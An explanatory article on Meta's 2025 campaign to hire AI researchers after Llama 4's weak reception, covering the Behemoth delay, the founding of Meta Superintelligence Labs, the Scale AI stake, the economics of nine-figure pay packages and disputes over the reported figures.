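# Meta's 2025 superintelligence hiring campaign and competition for researchers among AI labs

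## How Meta fell behind and what it could have done

In the summer of 2025, after the poor reception of Llama 4, the family of AI models it had released that April, Meta tried to hire leading AI researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several smaller firms. Goldman (2025), in *Meta's 'superintelligence' effort with Scale AI founder*, reported offers of seven to nine figures to dozens of researchers. Those who accepted joined a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The campaign is a well-documented case of how a company responds to falling behind in AI, and it bears on whether falling behind makes companies compete harder or ever leads them to slow down.

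### The companies, and what a frontier model takes

In mid-2025, three leading labs had the strongest AI models: OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI set off the current AI boom when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and makes the Gemini models. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. Meta was a trailing lab, meaning it was trying to build the strongest models but was behind.

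Meta had been doing AI research since at least 2013, when the French computer scientist Yann LeCun founded its laboratory, FAIR. A separate product group, GenAI, built the Llama large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can then write, answer questions and produce computer code. Meta published the models' weights, the numbers set during training that determine what a model does, so anyone could download and adapt them. Llama had earned Meta respect among developers. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, predicted that the models would become the "most advanced in the industry", according to CNBC's *From Llamas to Avocados* (2025).

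A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general ability reached so far. Building one takes compute (chips, data centers and electricity), data, and researchers. According to *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta's launch announcement, the company used 32,000 graphics processors to train the largest Llama 4 model on more than 30 trillion tokens of text, images and video. Tokens are words or pieces of words and their visual equivalents. A cluster that large takes years to assemble. In Patel's *Mark Zuckerberg*, a podcast interview from late April 2025, Zuckerberg said a very large computing cluster needs a new generation of chips that works reliably, networking, a building, permits and a supply of energy.

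Researchers decide how to use all this, and Meta's announcement describes many of their judgment calls. They threw out more than half of the example answers they had collected for teaching the smaller models, and 95 percent of those for the largest, because the examples were too easy. They also rebuilt the software for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a good score. A wrong decision on any of these can waste months of compute.

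Meta did not obviously lack computing power. Its advertising business brought in more than $40 billion a quarter, according to Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org*, and it planned to spend about $72 billion on data centers and other capital projects in 2025. Yet *Llama 4 Maverick*, a page in the research group Epoch AI's database of models, scores Meta's best released Llama 4 model level with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese company's model. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis considers Chinese labs "too compute poor" to reach the frontier. If that is right, access to chips alone cannot explain Llama 4's performance.

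### Llama 4 and the missing Behemoth

On April 5, 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick and previewed Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training. Behemoth had nearly two trillion parameters (weights), compared with 400 billion for Maverick and 109 billion for Scout. Meta trained the smaller models partly to imitate Behemoth's outputs. All three used a "mixture of experts" design, which saves computation by using only a fraction of the parameters for any one token. According to insiders quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler, some in GenAI had wanted to keep the older "dense" design, and DeepSeek's success with mixture of experts helped settle the disagreement.

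Meta announced that Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of tests, but many developers were unimpressed. OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek all had reasoning models, which spend extra computation working through a problem before answering, and Meta had none. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* noted that early results for Behemoth put it behind three such models, OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Maverick ranked 15th of 101 models on Epoch AI's composite index at its release, a poor result for a company that had promised to lead the industry. Its score of 132 was four points higher than that of a Llama model from July 2024. By December 2026 Maverick had dropped to 160th of 248.

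Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks chatbots by votes. Visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, which was enough for second place, but the version people could download was a different model. When LMArena, which operates the site, tested the downloadable version, it ranked much lower, and was 35th by the time of the Patel interview.

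LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had entered a model customized to please human voters (Willison, 2025). It also published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, and The Decoder (2025) observed that the customized model gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledged that Meta had a partial defense. The rules did not expressly forbid customized versions, and Meta had labeled its entry experimental. VentureBeat reported that Ahmad Al-Dahle, the head of GenAI, denied a more serious accusation, that Meta had trained its models on the test questions, and blamed uneven quality on hasty early installations of the models. Zuckerberg told Patel that it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version for the top of the Arena, and concluded that such rankings deserve little trust.

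Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the Arena in a single month before the launch. Every measured score includes some luck, so publishing only the best of many scores tends to overstate how good a model is. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would on average be about two standard deviations above the typical one. Google, OpenAI and Amazon also tested privately, and private testing has legitimate uses. Several of the paper's researchers work at Cohere, which competes with Meta and enters its own models in the Arena.

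The best-known inside account came later, in a *Financial Times* interview with LeCun that The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* summarized in January 2026. LeCun conceded that the "results were fudged a little bit" and explained that the team had used different models for different tests. He recalled that Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole GenAI organization. LeCun was leaving Meta after publicly disagreeing with its direction. He had also said that he had almost nothing to do with the language models after the first Llama, so his account of the testing is second-hand, though LMArena's findings support what he said about the Arena tests. Unnamed insiders also described a shake-up to CNBC, saying that Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, lost control of the AI division after the botched release.

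Zuckerberg had described Behemoth to Patel as Meta's first model "sort of at the frontier", so its release mattered a good deal, but Meta never released it. In mid-May *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had delayed the release from June to "fall or later" because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. The *Journal* also described senior executives as frustrated with the Llama 4 team. Nusca (2025), in *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, relayed the report and added that Meta had never publicly committed to a date. By July, according to a *New York Times* report relayed in TechCrunch's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*, Meta had finished training Behemoth, found the results underwhelming, and stopped testing it once the new laboratory opened. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company had never released everything it developed.

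### Six courses open to a trailing lab

By late spring, Meta had plenty of money, two modest models and a large one it did not want to show. A trailing lab in that position can keep developing with the staff it has, hire from rivals, buy a company, license a rival's model, specialize, or slow down. Meta combined most of these options.

Meta could have carried on with its existing staff, which would have been the least disruptive choice. Setbacks are common in this field, and the people who made the mistakes often understand them best. But Meta's executives blamed these people for Behemoth, and some of the good ones had already left. Goldman's June article lists a year of departures, including Boris Cherny, who left for Anthropic and created its programming tool Claude Code.

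Hiring from rivals brings in people who have already built what the company is trying to build. Buying a company brings in a team that already works together, but the owners have to agree to sell and competition authorities may object. Large technology firms had worked around the second obstacle with license-and-hire deals, in which a company hires a startup's leaders and licenses its technology, or buys a minority stake. Microsoft had done this with Inflection, Amazon with Adept and Google with Character AI. Goldman explained that regulators find such deals harder to block because no acquisition takes place.

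Another option was to license models from other companies, which Meta did on a small scale. Its video feed Vibes, launched in September 2025, ran on models from Black Forest Labs and Midjourney, according to CNBC. The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado*, citing *The New York Times*, reported in March 2026 that Meta's leaders had since discussed a much larger deal, to license Gemini temporarily, but had not reached a decision. Licensing gives a company's users a good model immediately but leaves the company dependent on a competitor.

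In April 2025, Zuckerberg himself seemed to favor specializing. He told Patel that Anthropic had concentrated on programming and OpenAI more on reasoning, while Meta would build a quick, natural personal assistant for everyday use, where people do not want to wait half a minute for an answer. This clearly makes sense for a company that depends on advertising, and analysts told Fortune (2025) that August that investors mostly wanted better products that would sell more ads. In the same interview with Patel, however, Zuckerberg said he found "pretty compelling" the argument that AI which automates AI research could set off very rapid progress. This process, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors, is called recursive self-improvement. If the first company to achieve it gains a decisive lead, a pleasant assistant would do little to make up for falling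 behind. Zuckerberg doubted that progress would be so fast, since chips and power stations take time to build. Whether specializing looked prudent or like giving up depends largely on how far one believes him about this.

Slowing down means choosing to do capability research more slowly, where capability research is work meant to make models more able rather than safer. Behemoth's postponement does not count, because Meta held the model back for being weak and kept trying to improve it. A company could slow its own research and still serve its users well by licensing another company's model, so slowing down is less commercially damaging than it sounds, though it does conflict with hiring expensive people to catch up.

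### The founding of Meta Superintelligence Labs

Zuckerberg announced his choice in a memo to staff on June 30, 2025, which Fortune (2025) obtained and published in full. "Developing superintelligence is coming into sight," he wrote, and he promised "personal superintelligence for everyone". Superintelligence has no agreed definition, but it usually means an intelligence that far surpasses humans in virtually every domain.

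The new organization, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), combined the teams that built the Llama models, the AI product teams and FAIR with a new lab for the next generation of models. Alexandr Wang, 28, led it as Meta's first chief AI officer. He had co-founded Scale AI, a training-data supplier in which Meta had just invested $14.3 billion. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software-hosting company GitHub, joined him to run products and applied research. The memo named eleven other recruits, most of them from OpenAI.

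The memo still included plans for Llama 4.1 and 4.2, alongside a "small talent-dense effort" to reach the frontier "in the next year or so". That effort became TBD Lab. In August Meta divided MSL into four parts: TBD Lab under Wang, FAIR, Friedman's product group, and an infrastructure team. TBD Lab sat near Zuckerberg's office and stayed off the company's internal social network, and CNBC's sources compared it to a separate startup. But Aparna Ramani, a Meta executive of nearly ten years, oversaw the distribution of compute within MSL, so the lab did not control all the resources it needed.

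Wang's appointment was risky. Goldman pointed out at the time that he was not a computer scientist and that Meta's many scientists might not take to him. LeCun, who now reported to Wang, later called him "inexperienced" in research but said he learned fast. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, LeCun also said the new arrangement pulled FAIR away from long-term research and toward TBD Lab's short-term aims.

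Meta's commitment to open models weakened too. Within two weeks of the lab's founding, Wang and a few colleagues were discussing a closed model, whose weights Meta would not release. At the end of July, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, Nolan (2025) connected this shift with Zuckerberg's stated worries about the risks of superintelligence. CNBC's sources gave a more commercial reason, saying that some people at Meta resented that DeepSeek had built on parts of Llama's design.

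### Timeline, April 2025 to November 2026

- April 5, 2025: Meta releases Llama 4 Scout and Maverick and previews Behemoth.
- Mid-May 2025: *The Wall Street Journal* reports that Meta has postponed Behemoth.
- June 2025: Meta invests in Scale AI, and Wang moves to Meta.
- June 30, 2025: Zuckerberg announces Meta Superintelligence Labs.
- July 2025: Wang's group discusses giving up Behemoth for a closed model.
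- August 2025: Meta divides MSL into four groups.
- October 2025: Meta cuts 600 jobs in MSL.
- November 2025: LeCun leaves his post to found a startup.
- December 2025: CNBC reports that Meta is building a new model, Avocado, and may keep it closed.
- March 2026: *The New York Times* reports that Meta has postponed Avocado until at least May.
- April 8, 2026: Meta releases Muse Spark, the first model from MSL.
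- August 10, 2026: Meta releases Muse Glimmer, a smaller model with open weights.
- November 2026: Wang warns that superintelligence could lead to human disempowerment or extinction.

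## Why a company that is behind bids for researchers

Nine-figure pay for a researcher looks less strange beside Meta's spending on data centers, which ran to tens of billions of dollars a year. A small number of people decided how the chips in those data centers would be used. Applying a better training method to a large cluster takes little more work than applying it to a small one, so the more a company spends on compute, the more a good researcher is worth to it.

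### Zuckerberg's reasons

In *Inside Zuckerberg's AI Playbook*, an interview for the technology news site The Information, Lessin (2025) asked Zuckerberg about reported pay packages of $100 million or $200 million. Zuckerberg said that many of the specifics "aren't accurate by themselves". But he argued that a company about to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on compute should do "whatever it takes" to get the "50 or 70" top researchers it needs, because their pay is "still quite small" next to the overall investment.

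This only works if the team is small. Zuckerberg told Lessin he wanted "the smallest group of people who can fit the whole thing in their head". Two weeks later, on Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), he contrasted this with Instagram and the advertising system, where hundreds or thousands of people can test improvements without each understanding the whole. The Executive Brief's *Zuckerberg says breakthroughs need a dozen elite AI researchers, not hundreds* quotes him putting the number at "a dozen or a couple dozen people".

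Small teams also helped Zuckerberg recruit. Candidates for management jobs used to ask him how large their responsibilities would be. He told Lessin that researchers wanted "the fewest number of people reporting to me and the most GPUs" (graphics processors). With many chips and a small team, Meta expected to offer more compute per researcher than anyone else. In *Meta's AI Relativity Theory*, Siegler expected rivals to turn this into another spending race, since Google and Amazon could afford as much compute as Meta.

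Zuckerberg also told Lessin that nobody knew when superintelligence would arrive, but that he wanted Meta to "bet and act as if" it were only two or three years away. A company planning for that timeline has much more reason to pay so much for a team that summer than one that expects superintelligence in fifteen years.

### What one package has to earn

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* relayed a WIRED report that Meta's top packages reached $300 million over four years, or $75 million a year. That is about 0.1 percent of Meta's yearly capital spending, taken as a round $70 billion. If a recruit gets 0.1 percent more out of the same equipment, Meta gains roughly as much as it would from buying 0.1 percent more equipment, at about the same price. More generally, if a recruit costs *w* a year and improves the use of yearly spending *K* by a fraction *g*, the hire pays for itself when *g* is greater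 than *w*/*K*.

Meta (2026) reported actual capital spending of $72.22 billion for 2025, which barely changes the result. In October 2026 the company forecast spending of $135 billion to $145 billion for 2026, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). At that level, the same package needs a gain of only about 0.05 percent.

*K* is too big. In the spring of 2025, Meta (2025) expected most of that year's capital spending to go to its core business, and Susan Li, the chief financial officer, repeated this on Meta's *First Quarter 2025 Results Follow Up Call* (2025). The core business includes the systems that rank posts and choose advertisements, which a researcher training a frontier model may never use. That leaves less than half for everything else, and Meta does not publish the share that goes to frontier models. Capital spending also buys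 equipment that lasts for several years. Depreciation, the accounting charge for a year's wear and aging, is arguably a fairer measure of what the equipment costs to use, and it was only $18.6 billion in 2025.

| Spending that the recruit improves | Amount | Gain needed to cover $75 million |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast capital spending for 2026 (midpoint) | $140 billion | 0.05% |
| All capital spending in 2025 | $72.2 billion | 0.10% |
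| Half of capital spending in 2025 | $36.1 billion | 0.21% |
| Depreciation in 2025 | $18.6 billion | 0.40% |
| A tenth of capital spending in 2025 | $7.2 billion | 1.04% |

Even a 1 percent gain is a modest expectation for an excellent researcher. Frontier and core spending also overlap, because Meta wanted its best models to improve its feeds and advertising. But every row is based on the assumption that the equipment is worth what Meta paid for it. If Meta has built too much, getting slightly more out of the equipment is worth less.

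It is harder to establish whether a given recruit delivers the gain. A lab can measure the value of a new technique by training two small models, one with it and one without, but a colleague of the recruit might have found the same technique a month later. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists among the biggest unknowns how fast the labs' methods are improving and how the labs divide research spending among people, data and computing. Outsiders know even less than the labs do, because without those totals they can't work out one person's share.

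The team as a whole is easier to judge. Fifty people paid $75 million a year each would cost $3.75 billion a year, which is 5.2 percent of Meta's 2025 capital spending and more than 10 percent of the part that did not go to the core business. That rate is based on $300 million, the reported top of the range, so the actual cost was presumably lower. A gain large enough to match that cost should be visible in the company's models.

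Existing staff also notice what newcomers earn. If one expensive recruit leads a few hundred colleagues to ask for more, their raises could easily cost more than the recruit. Meta's share-based pay came to $20.4 billion in 2025, so raising it by 1 percent would cost $204 million a year, more than two and a half of these packages. Share-based pay grew by 22 percent that year, while the number of employees grew by 6 percent. On Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Li attributed faster growth in employee pay to technical hires, "particularly AI talent", but the accounts do not separate new packages from raises for existing staff.

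### Could more chips have done the job?

Meta might have tried to make up for weaker research by running more experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, which measures how well compute can replace researchers. The estimate is based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of compute and staff from 2014 to 2024 as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. If the elasticity is above 1, a lab can readily swap compute for people, but if it is near zero, adding either one achieves almost nothing without adding the other.

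Whitfill and Wu's simplest model gave an estimate of 2.58, because the labs bought far more compute per employee as its price fell. But frontier models were growing so quickly that a single experiment near their size became more expensive, even though each calculation became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted those large experiments instead of raw compute, the estimate dropped to about zero.

If the 2.58 estimate is right, a company with plenty of chips, like Meta, could get by with ordinary researchers. If the estimate near zero is right, Meta's new clusters would be of little use without more people who could use them well, so high bids make sense. Llama 4 fits the estimate near zero better, since Meta had plenty of chips and still produced a mediocre model, but that is one case. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and had to guess how much compute went to research. They also treated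 all employees as equally able, so their estimates don't measure how much more a star contributes than a competent colleague.

### Superstar pay

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen gave two reasons why a few performers earn so much more than others who are nearly as good. Several mediocre performances do not add up to one excellent one, and recording and broadcasting let one performer reach an enormous audience at little extra cost. A slightly better singer can therefore take most of the market.

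Frontier research has both features to some degree. Ten people who cannot stop a large training run from going wrong do not replace one who can, and that person's fix works across the whole cluster. Suppose one candidate would improve the use of $72 billion of equipment by 0.3 percent and another by 0.2 percent. The better candidate is worth $72 million a year more to Meta, but only $7 million more to a company with a tenth of the equipment. Competing bids and counteroffers determine how much of that extra value the researcher receives.

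The market for AI models may magnify the difference further. In October 2025 Zuckerberg told analysts that "being the best in a given area will drive great returns", and that the company with the best version of each capability would get much of that capability's value. Avi Goldfarb, who studies AI at the University of Toronto's business school, pointed out in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley* that Meta had made $62.4 billion in profit in 2024, so a person who could raise that by 10 percent would be underpaid at $100 million. But he doubted that AI is necessarily a winner-take-all market, and because its effects are so uncertain, he thought it "not obvious that they're being over- or underpaid".

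### What a rival's researcher brings

A company that hires a researcher from a competitor can gain the person's skills and knowledge of what the competitor has tried, and can benefit from the competitor's loss.

Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the best people combine strong programming with several branches of mathematics and years of practice on giant computer systems. Few places outside the leading labs have such systems. Skilled people also attract others. Amy Anton, a recruiter at the investment firm Lightspeed who used to hire for Google DeepMind, compared a famous researcher to a star quarterback whom other players want to join. An opinion column, Advisor Perspectives' *Zuckerberg's $100 Million AI Job Offers Are Paying Off*, attributed such a "halo effect" to Meta's early hires. If they are right, the first few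 recruits were worth more to Meta than the work they did themselves, which would justify paying them more than later arrivals.

A more specific reason to hire a rival's researchers is their unwritten knowledge. Labs publish some of their successes and very few of their failures, so an outsider can't tell from the papers which promising ideas broke down at full scale, but someone who worked there can. In April 2025 Meta had no reasoning model, while OpenAI had been selling one for months, and seven of the eleven recruits on Wang's list had worked at OpenAI. Such people could help Meta avoid some expensive mistakes, even if they wrote no code there.

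The knowledge that recruits bring is probably the best reason for a company that is behind to bid more than one that is ahead. A trailing lab that hires from a leading one may learn a great deal about how to build a better model, while a leading lab that hires from a trailing one gets a capable person but learns little. The knowledge goes out of date within months as methods change, though, and a second recruit from the same team mostly brings what the first already brought. California, where Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce most noncompete agreements, but trade-secret law still forbids recruits to hand over a former employer's confidential methods. In practice, it is hard to separate those secrets from general experience.

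When a researcher leaves, the competitor keeps its methods but loses the person, and it may have to pay more to keep everyone else. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), by Steven Salop and David Scheffman, analyzes this kind of pressure and shows that a firm can profit by raising the price of something its competitors need, even when it has to pay more itself, provided the increase hurts them enough by comparison.

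Meta was well placed to do this to startups. Its revenue was $201 billion in 2025. Axios put OpenAI's recurring revenue that summer at $10 billion a year and Anthropic's at $4 billion. If competition for staff added $1 billion to each company's annual pay bill, the increase would equal 0.5 percent of Meta's revenue, 10 percent of OpenAI's and 25 percent of Anthropic's. Startups can reduce the cash they need by paying in shares, but this dilutes their existing shareholders.

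However, it is doubtful that this was Meta's motive. Zuckerberg told Lessin that Meta was "not trying to target anyone individually", and a company that simply wanted good researchers would have made much the same offers. The tactic would also do little harm to Google, which could match Meta's pay. If Meta spent heavily to weaken OpenAI, Google would benefit too, at no expense. Higher pay at rival labs is better understood as a side effect of the campaign, whether or not Meta welcomed it.

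### Weeks for people, years for data centers

Meta could not have caught up by the end of 2025 by ordering more data centers that summer. Zuckerberg told Lessin that he did not want his builders to spend four years on concrete buildings, so Meta was putting some of its chips in weatherproof tents. Even so, he expected Prometheus, the first of its new giant clusters, only in 2026, and Hyperion, a larger one, would take several years to reach its full size. He also thought superintelligence might arrive in two or three years, so a conventional data center begun in 2025 could open after it did.

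Researchers were the one important input that a company with cash and a weak model could change within a single quarter, because they only had to accept an offer, resign and start work. Meta's hiring drive began in June 2025, and by the end of that month Zuckerberg could name eleven recruits besides Wang and Friedman.

The slow construction also made hiring more urgent. Meta had already committed to the clusters, and chips lose value whether or not they are put to good use. Depreciation across the whole company averaged $51 million a day in 2025, so a $75 million salary equals about a day and a half of depreciation. If better researchers brought a useful model forward by even a few weeks, they could plausibly cover their pay. But researchers who can arrive within weeks can also leave that quickly, unlike a data center.

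### What stays behind

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, credited his company's success to "a culture that is good at repeatable innovation", according to Axios. This is a serious objection, though he had an obvious interest in raising it while Meta was courting his staff. A researcher who changes labs leaves behind the old lab's data, its software for running experiments and the colleagues who catch mistakes. Anton, who recruits such researchers, similarly said that a company gains little from "a trophy case of researchers" who do not work well together.

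Zuckerberg's idea of a small group that understands the whole system supports this objection as much as it supports his bids. If the understanding belongs to the group, a member who leaves takes only part of it. And if Llama 4 suffered from poor coordination, new hires could run into the same trouble. He seems to have seen the problem. According to *Mark Zuckerberg says this Superintelligence Labs team has a flat leadership structure* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), by September he was comparing the new lab to "a group science project" and promising it no deadlines from above.

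The best-known evidence on whether star employees perform as well after changing firms is *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008), a study of top-ranked Wall Street stock analysts by Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda. On average, the performance of analysts who changed employers fell immediately and stayed lower for at least five years. The drop was worst for those who moved alone or to a weaker firm. Analysts who brought teammates or joined a firm with better resources showed no significant decline.

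Nobody has a comparable record for people who move between AI labs. If the pattern among stock analysts holds for them, Meta was right to hire several people from the same company and to promise them more compute. But its models were weaker than those at the companies they had left, and the new hires would have to learn Meta's software and data while working beside the people whose models they had been hired to replace.

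## What Meta offered, who accepted and who refused

In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which pays contract workers to label data for training AI. The deal was Meta's biggest expense in the campaign, and it brought in Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and a handful of his colleagues. A source briefed on the discussions said hiring Wang was the main reason for the investment, according to RTÉ.

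### The Scale AI deal

Early reports differed slightly on the price of Meta's stake in Scale AI. The Information's *Meta to Pay Nearly $15 Billion for Scale AI Stake* put it at $14.8 billion, and Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) at about $15 billion. Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Scale, gave $14.35 billion, which fits the announced valuation of just over $29 billion. Meta recorded $13.79 billion of the price as an investment in its accounts for the quarter, which the website Equibles reproduces, but those accounts do not explain what the rest paid for.

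The money went to Scale's shareholders, including employees with vested shares, who also kept a stake in the company. Bloomberg's *Meta Taps Scale’s `AI Whisperer’ Wang to Speed AI Turnaround* (2025) valued Wang's cash and equity in the deal at more than $5 billion. That reflects his existing stake in a company he co-founded, so it is not comparable with a salary. The size of his stake probably explains why Meta bought into Scale. A founder with billions of dollars tied up in a private company has little reason to leave it for a signing bonus, and the deal let Wang turn part of his holding into cash.

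Barron's' *AI Developers for $100 Million?* exaggerated in describing Meta's Scale AI deal as essentially spending $14 billion on one employee, since Meta also got nearly half of an established business. The deal did make that business less valuable, though. Platformer's *Meta looks for an AI reset* reported that Scale expected Google DeepMind and OpenAI to leave because they feared Meta would learn something from their orders. Google decided to leave within days, according to Reuters' *Meta's $14.8B Scale AI deal seen as new test for AI partnerships* (2025). Meta had agreed to spend much more with Scale, which would offset some of the loss. If the stake lost half its value, Meta effectively paid about $7 billion for Wang, a few of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees and a closer relationship with a data supplier.

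Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes. Buying control would have required a review by US antitrust regulators, but this deal did not. Meta had particular reason to avoid a review because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had just spent six weeks in court arguing that Meta competed unfairly, partly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp, and wanted a judge to break up the company.

Regulators could still scrutinize the deal despite its structure. Axios' *Meta's big AI deal could invite antitrust scrutiny* (2025) noted that they can investigate investments that don't give the investor control, although they rarely do. They can also object when one person helps run two competing companies. Wang stayed on Scale's board after joining Meta, and two sources told Reuters that his access to information would be restricted.

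Recent FTC decisions favored Meta, however. The agency had examined Amazon's deal with Adept and taken no action, and it had still taken none on Microsoft's $650 million arrangement with Inflection more than a year after it began looking into it. David Olson, who teaches antitrust law at Boston College, told Reuters that the non-voting stake gave Meta "a lot of protection". The deal was also fast. The Verge's *Meta held talks to buy Thinking Machines, Perplexity, and Safe Superintelligence* reported that Wang said goodbye to his staff at Scale on a Friday and was in Meta's office on Monday.

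### The startups that would not sell

Zuckerberg also approached two startups founded by former OpenAI leaders. Ilya Sutskever, once OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024, and by 2025 it was valued at $32 billion. Entrepreneur's *Meta Poaches the CEO of a $32 Billion AI Startup* reports that, according to CNBC's sources, Sutskever refused both to sell SSI and to join Meta.

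Meta then hired SSI's chief executive, Daniel Gross, and Nat Friedman, who ran an investment fund with him. The Information reported that Meta discussed buying out part of the fund, which was worth billions of dollars on paper. As with Wang, Meta was trying to free them from investments that might have kept them from joining.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025, and more than 20 OpenAI colleagues followed her. The company had raised $2 billion by the summer without releasing a product. Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass* that Zuckerberg offered to buy the company and Murati said no. He then approached more than a dozen of her roughly 50 employees. He most wanted Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder who had spent 11 years at Meta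 before leaving for OpenAI in 2023. Tulloch and everyone else he approached at the startup turned him down that summer.

It is unclear how far the talks with either company got. The Verge's sources said that these talks, and similar ones with the AI search company Perplexity, never reached a formal offer, partly because of disagreements about price and strategy. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told the *Journal* that Meta was not interested in acquiring Thinking Machines, which leaves open whether it had been interested earlier. The accounts are compatible if Zuckerberg informally proposed a purchase and Murati rejected it before anyone drew up terms.

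### What was in a package

No contract from the campaign has become public, so outsiders have to infer the terms from news reports. Salary was probably a minor part of the packages. Barron's cites a US Census Bureau survey in which the highest-paid private-sector software developer made $1.1 million a year. Even that salary would contribute only $4.4 million to a four-year package, and the rest had to come from bonuses and shares.

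Tulloch's history shows how much the market had changed. In February 2016 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote to Elon Musk that Tulloch was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook (now Meta) and was "very close to saying yes" to OpenAI. OpenAI was offering recruits a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 annual bonus. Tulloch worried about the pay cut and did not join until seven years later.

Some of the cash that Meta offered in 2025 replaced shares that people would forfeit by leaving their employers. Companies usually hand over promised shares in installments over several years, and employees who quit lose the remaining installments. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* lists compensation for this loss among the terms of Meta's offers, along with large cash bonuses. If a researcher at OpenAI would forfeit $40 million and Meta offered $100 million over the same period, the researcher would gain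 only $60 million by moving. Reported totals therefore overstate people's gains, by an amount that depends on what each of them forfeited.

Meta reportedly offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, $250 million over four years, with up to $100 million of it in the first year. An even split would have paid $62.5 million a year. If Meta paid the full $100 million in the first year, an average of $50 million would remain for each of the other three. Large early payments appeal to someone who doubts that the project will last, but they also reduce how much money that person would give up by leaving after a year.

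Other payments depended on results. According to Jin and Hagey, Meta offered Tulloch a package of about $1 billion that "top bonuses and extraordinary stock performance" could have raised to $1.5 billion over at least six years. If the whole billion had been in ordinary shares, they would have had to rise only 50 percent, or about 7 percent a year over six years, which is not extraordinary for a technology company. So either the bonuses and shares came with tougher conditions, or the first billion already included some of the hoped-for gains. Stone stressed that any such package depended on a rising share price.

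Meta also offered recruits ample compute, which is harder to guarantee than pay because a recruit has little recourse if a colleague's project gets the chips first.

Some candidates had little time to decide. In a message to OpenAI staff that WIRED published, a research leader complained of "exploding offers", which lapse unless the candidate accepts quickly. It is unclear how often Meta set such deadlines or how short they were.

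Zuckerberg did much of the recruiting himself. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg has an AI talent problem*, relayed reports that he was meeting candidates at his homes in Lake Tahoe and Palo Alto for a team of about 50. Fortune (2025) reported that he kept a "literal list" of the people he wanted. He phoned Deitke, and he and Wang both sent Tulloch many messages. His personal involvement showed candidates that the project mattered to the person who controlled the budget, and it let Meta improve an offer quickly. *The New York Times*, republished in The Star as *AI researchers are negotiating US$250mil pay packages. Just like NBA stars* (2025), reported that Meta first offered Deitke around $125 million over four years. According to Newser's *Bidding Wars for AI's Top Talent Would Make an NBA Star Blush* (2025), he held out and Zuckerberg doubled the offer.

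According to Storyboard18, Deitke consulted other researchers before he accepted, and researchers used chat groups to compare offers and plan their negotiations. When candidates share this information, others soon ask for as much as the highest offer. This sharing probably raised Meta's costs, and it helps explain why so many figures reached the press.

### How reliable the figures are

The most famous figure, a $100 million signing bonus, is also one of the most weakly supported. Sam Altman said on the podcast *Uncapped* in June 2025 that Meta was offering his employees bonuses of that size. He could have heard this from people who received offers, but he also ran a competitor, and the story made Meta look desperate and his own staff loyal. Fortune (2025) noted his boast that no one significant had accepted. By the end of the month, Gurman and Wagner (2025), in *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers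 for Superintelligence team*, had reported hires from OpenAI, and Sternlicht (2025), in *Meta poaches OpenAI researchers for ‘superintelligence’ effort*, judged that Altman appeared to be at least partly wrong.

Lucas Beyer, who was leaving OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta with two colleagues, wrote on X that they had not received $100 million signing bonuses. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told a company meeting that offers on that scale were for a few senior leaders and combined several kinds of pay. Bort and Temkin (2025) concluded in *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers* that Meta was making multimillion-dollar offers but that nobody was getting a $100 million signing bonus.

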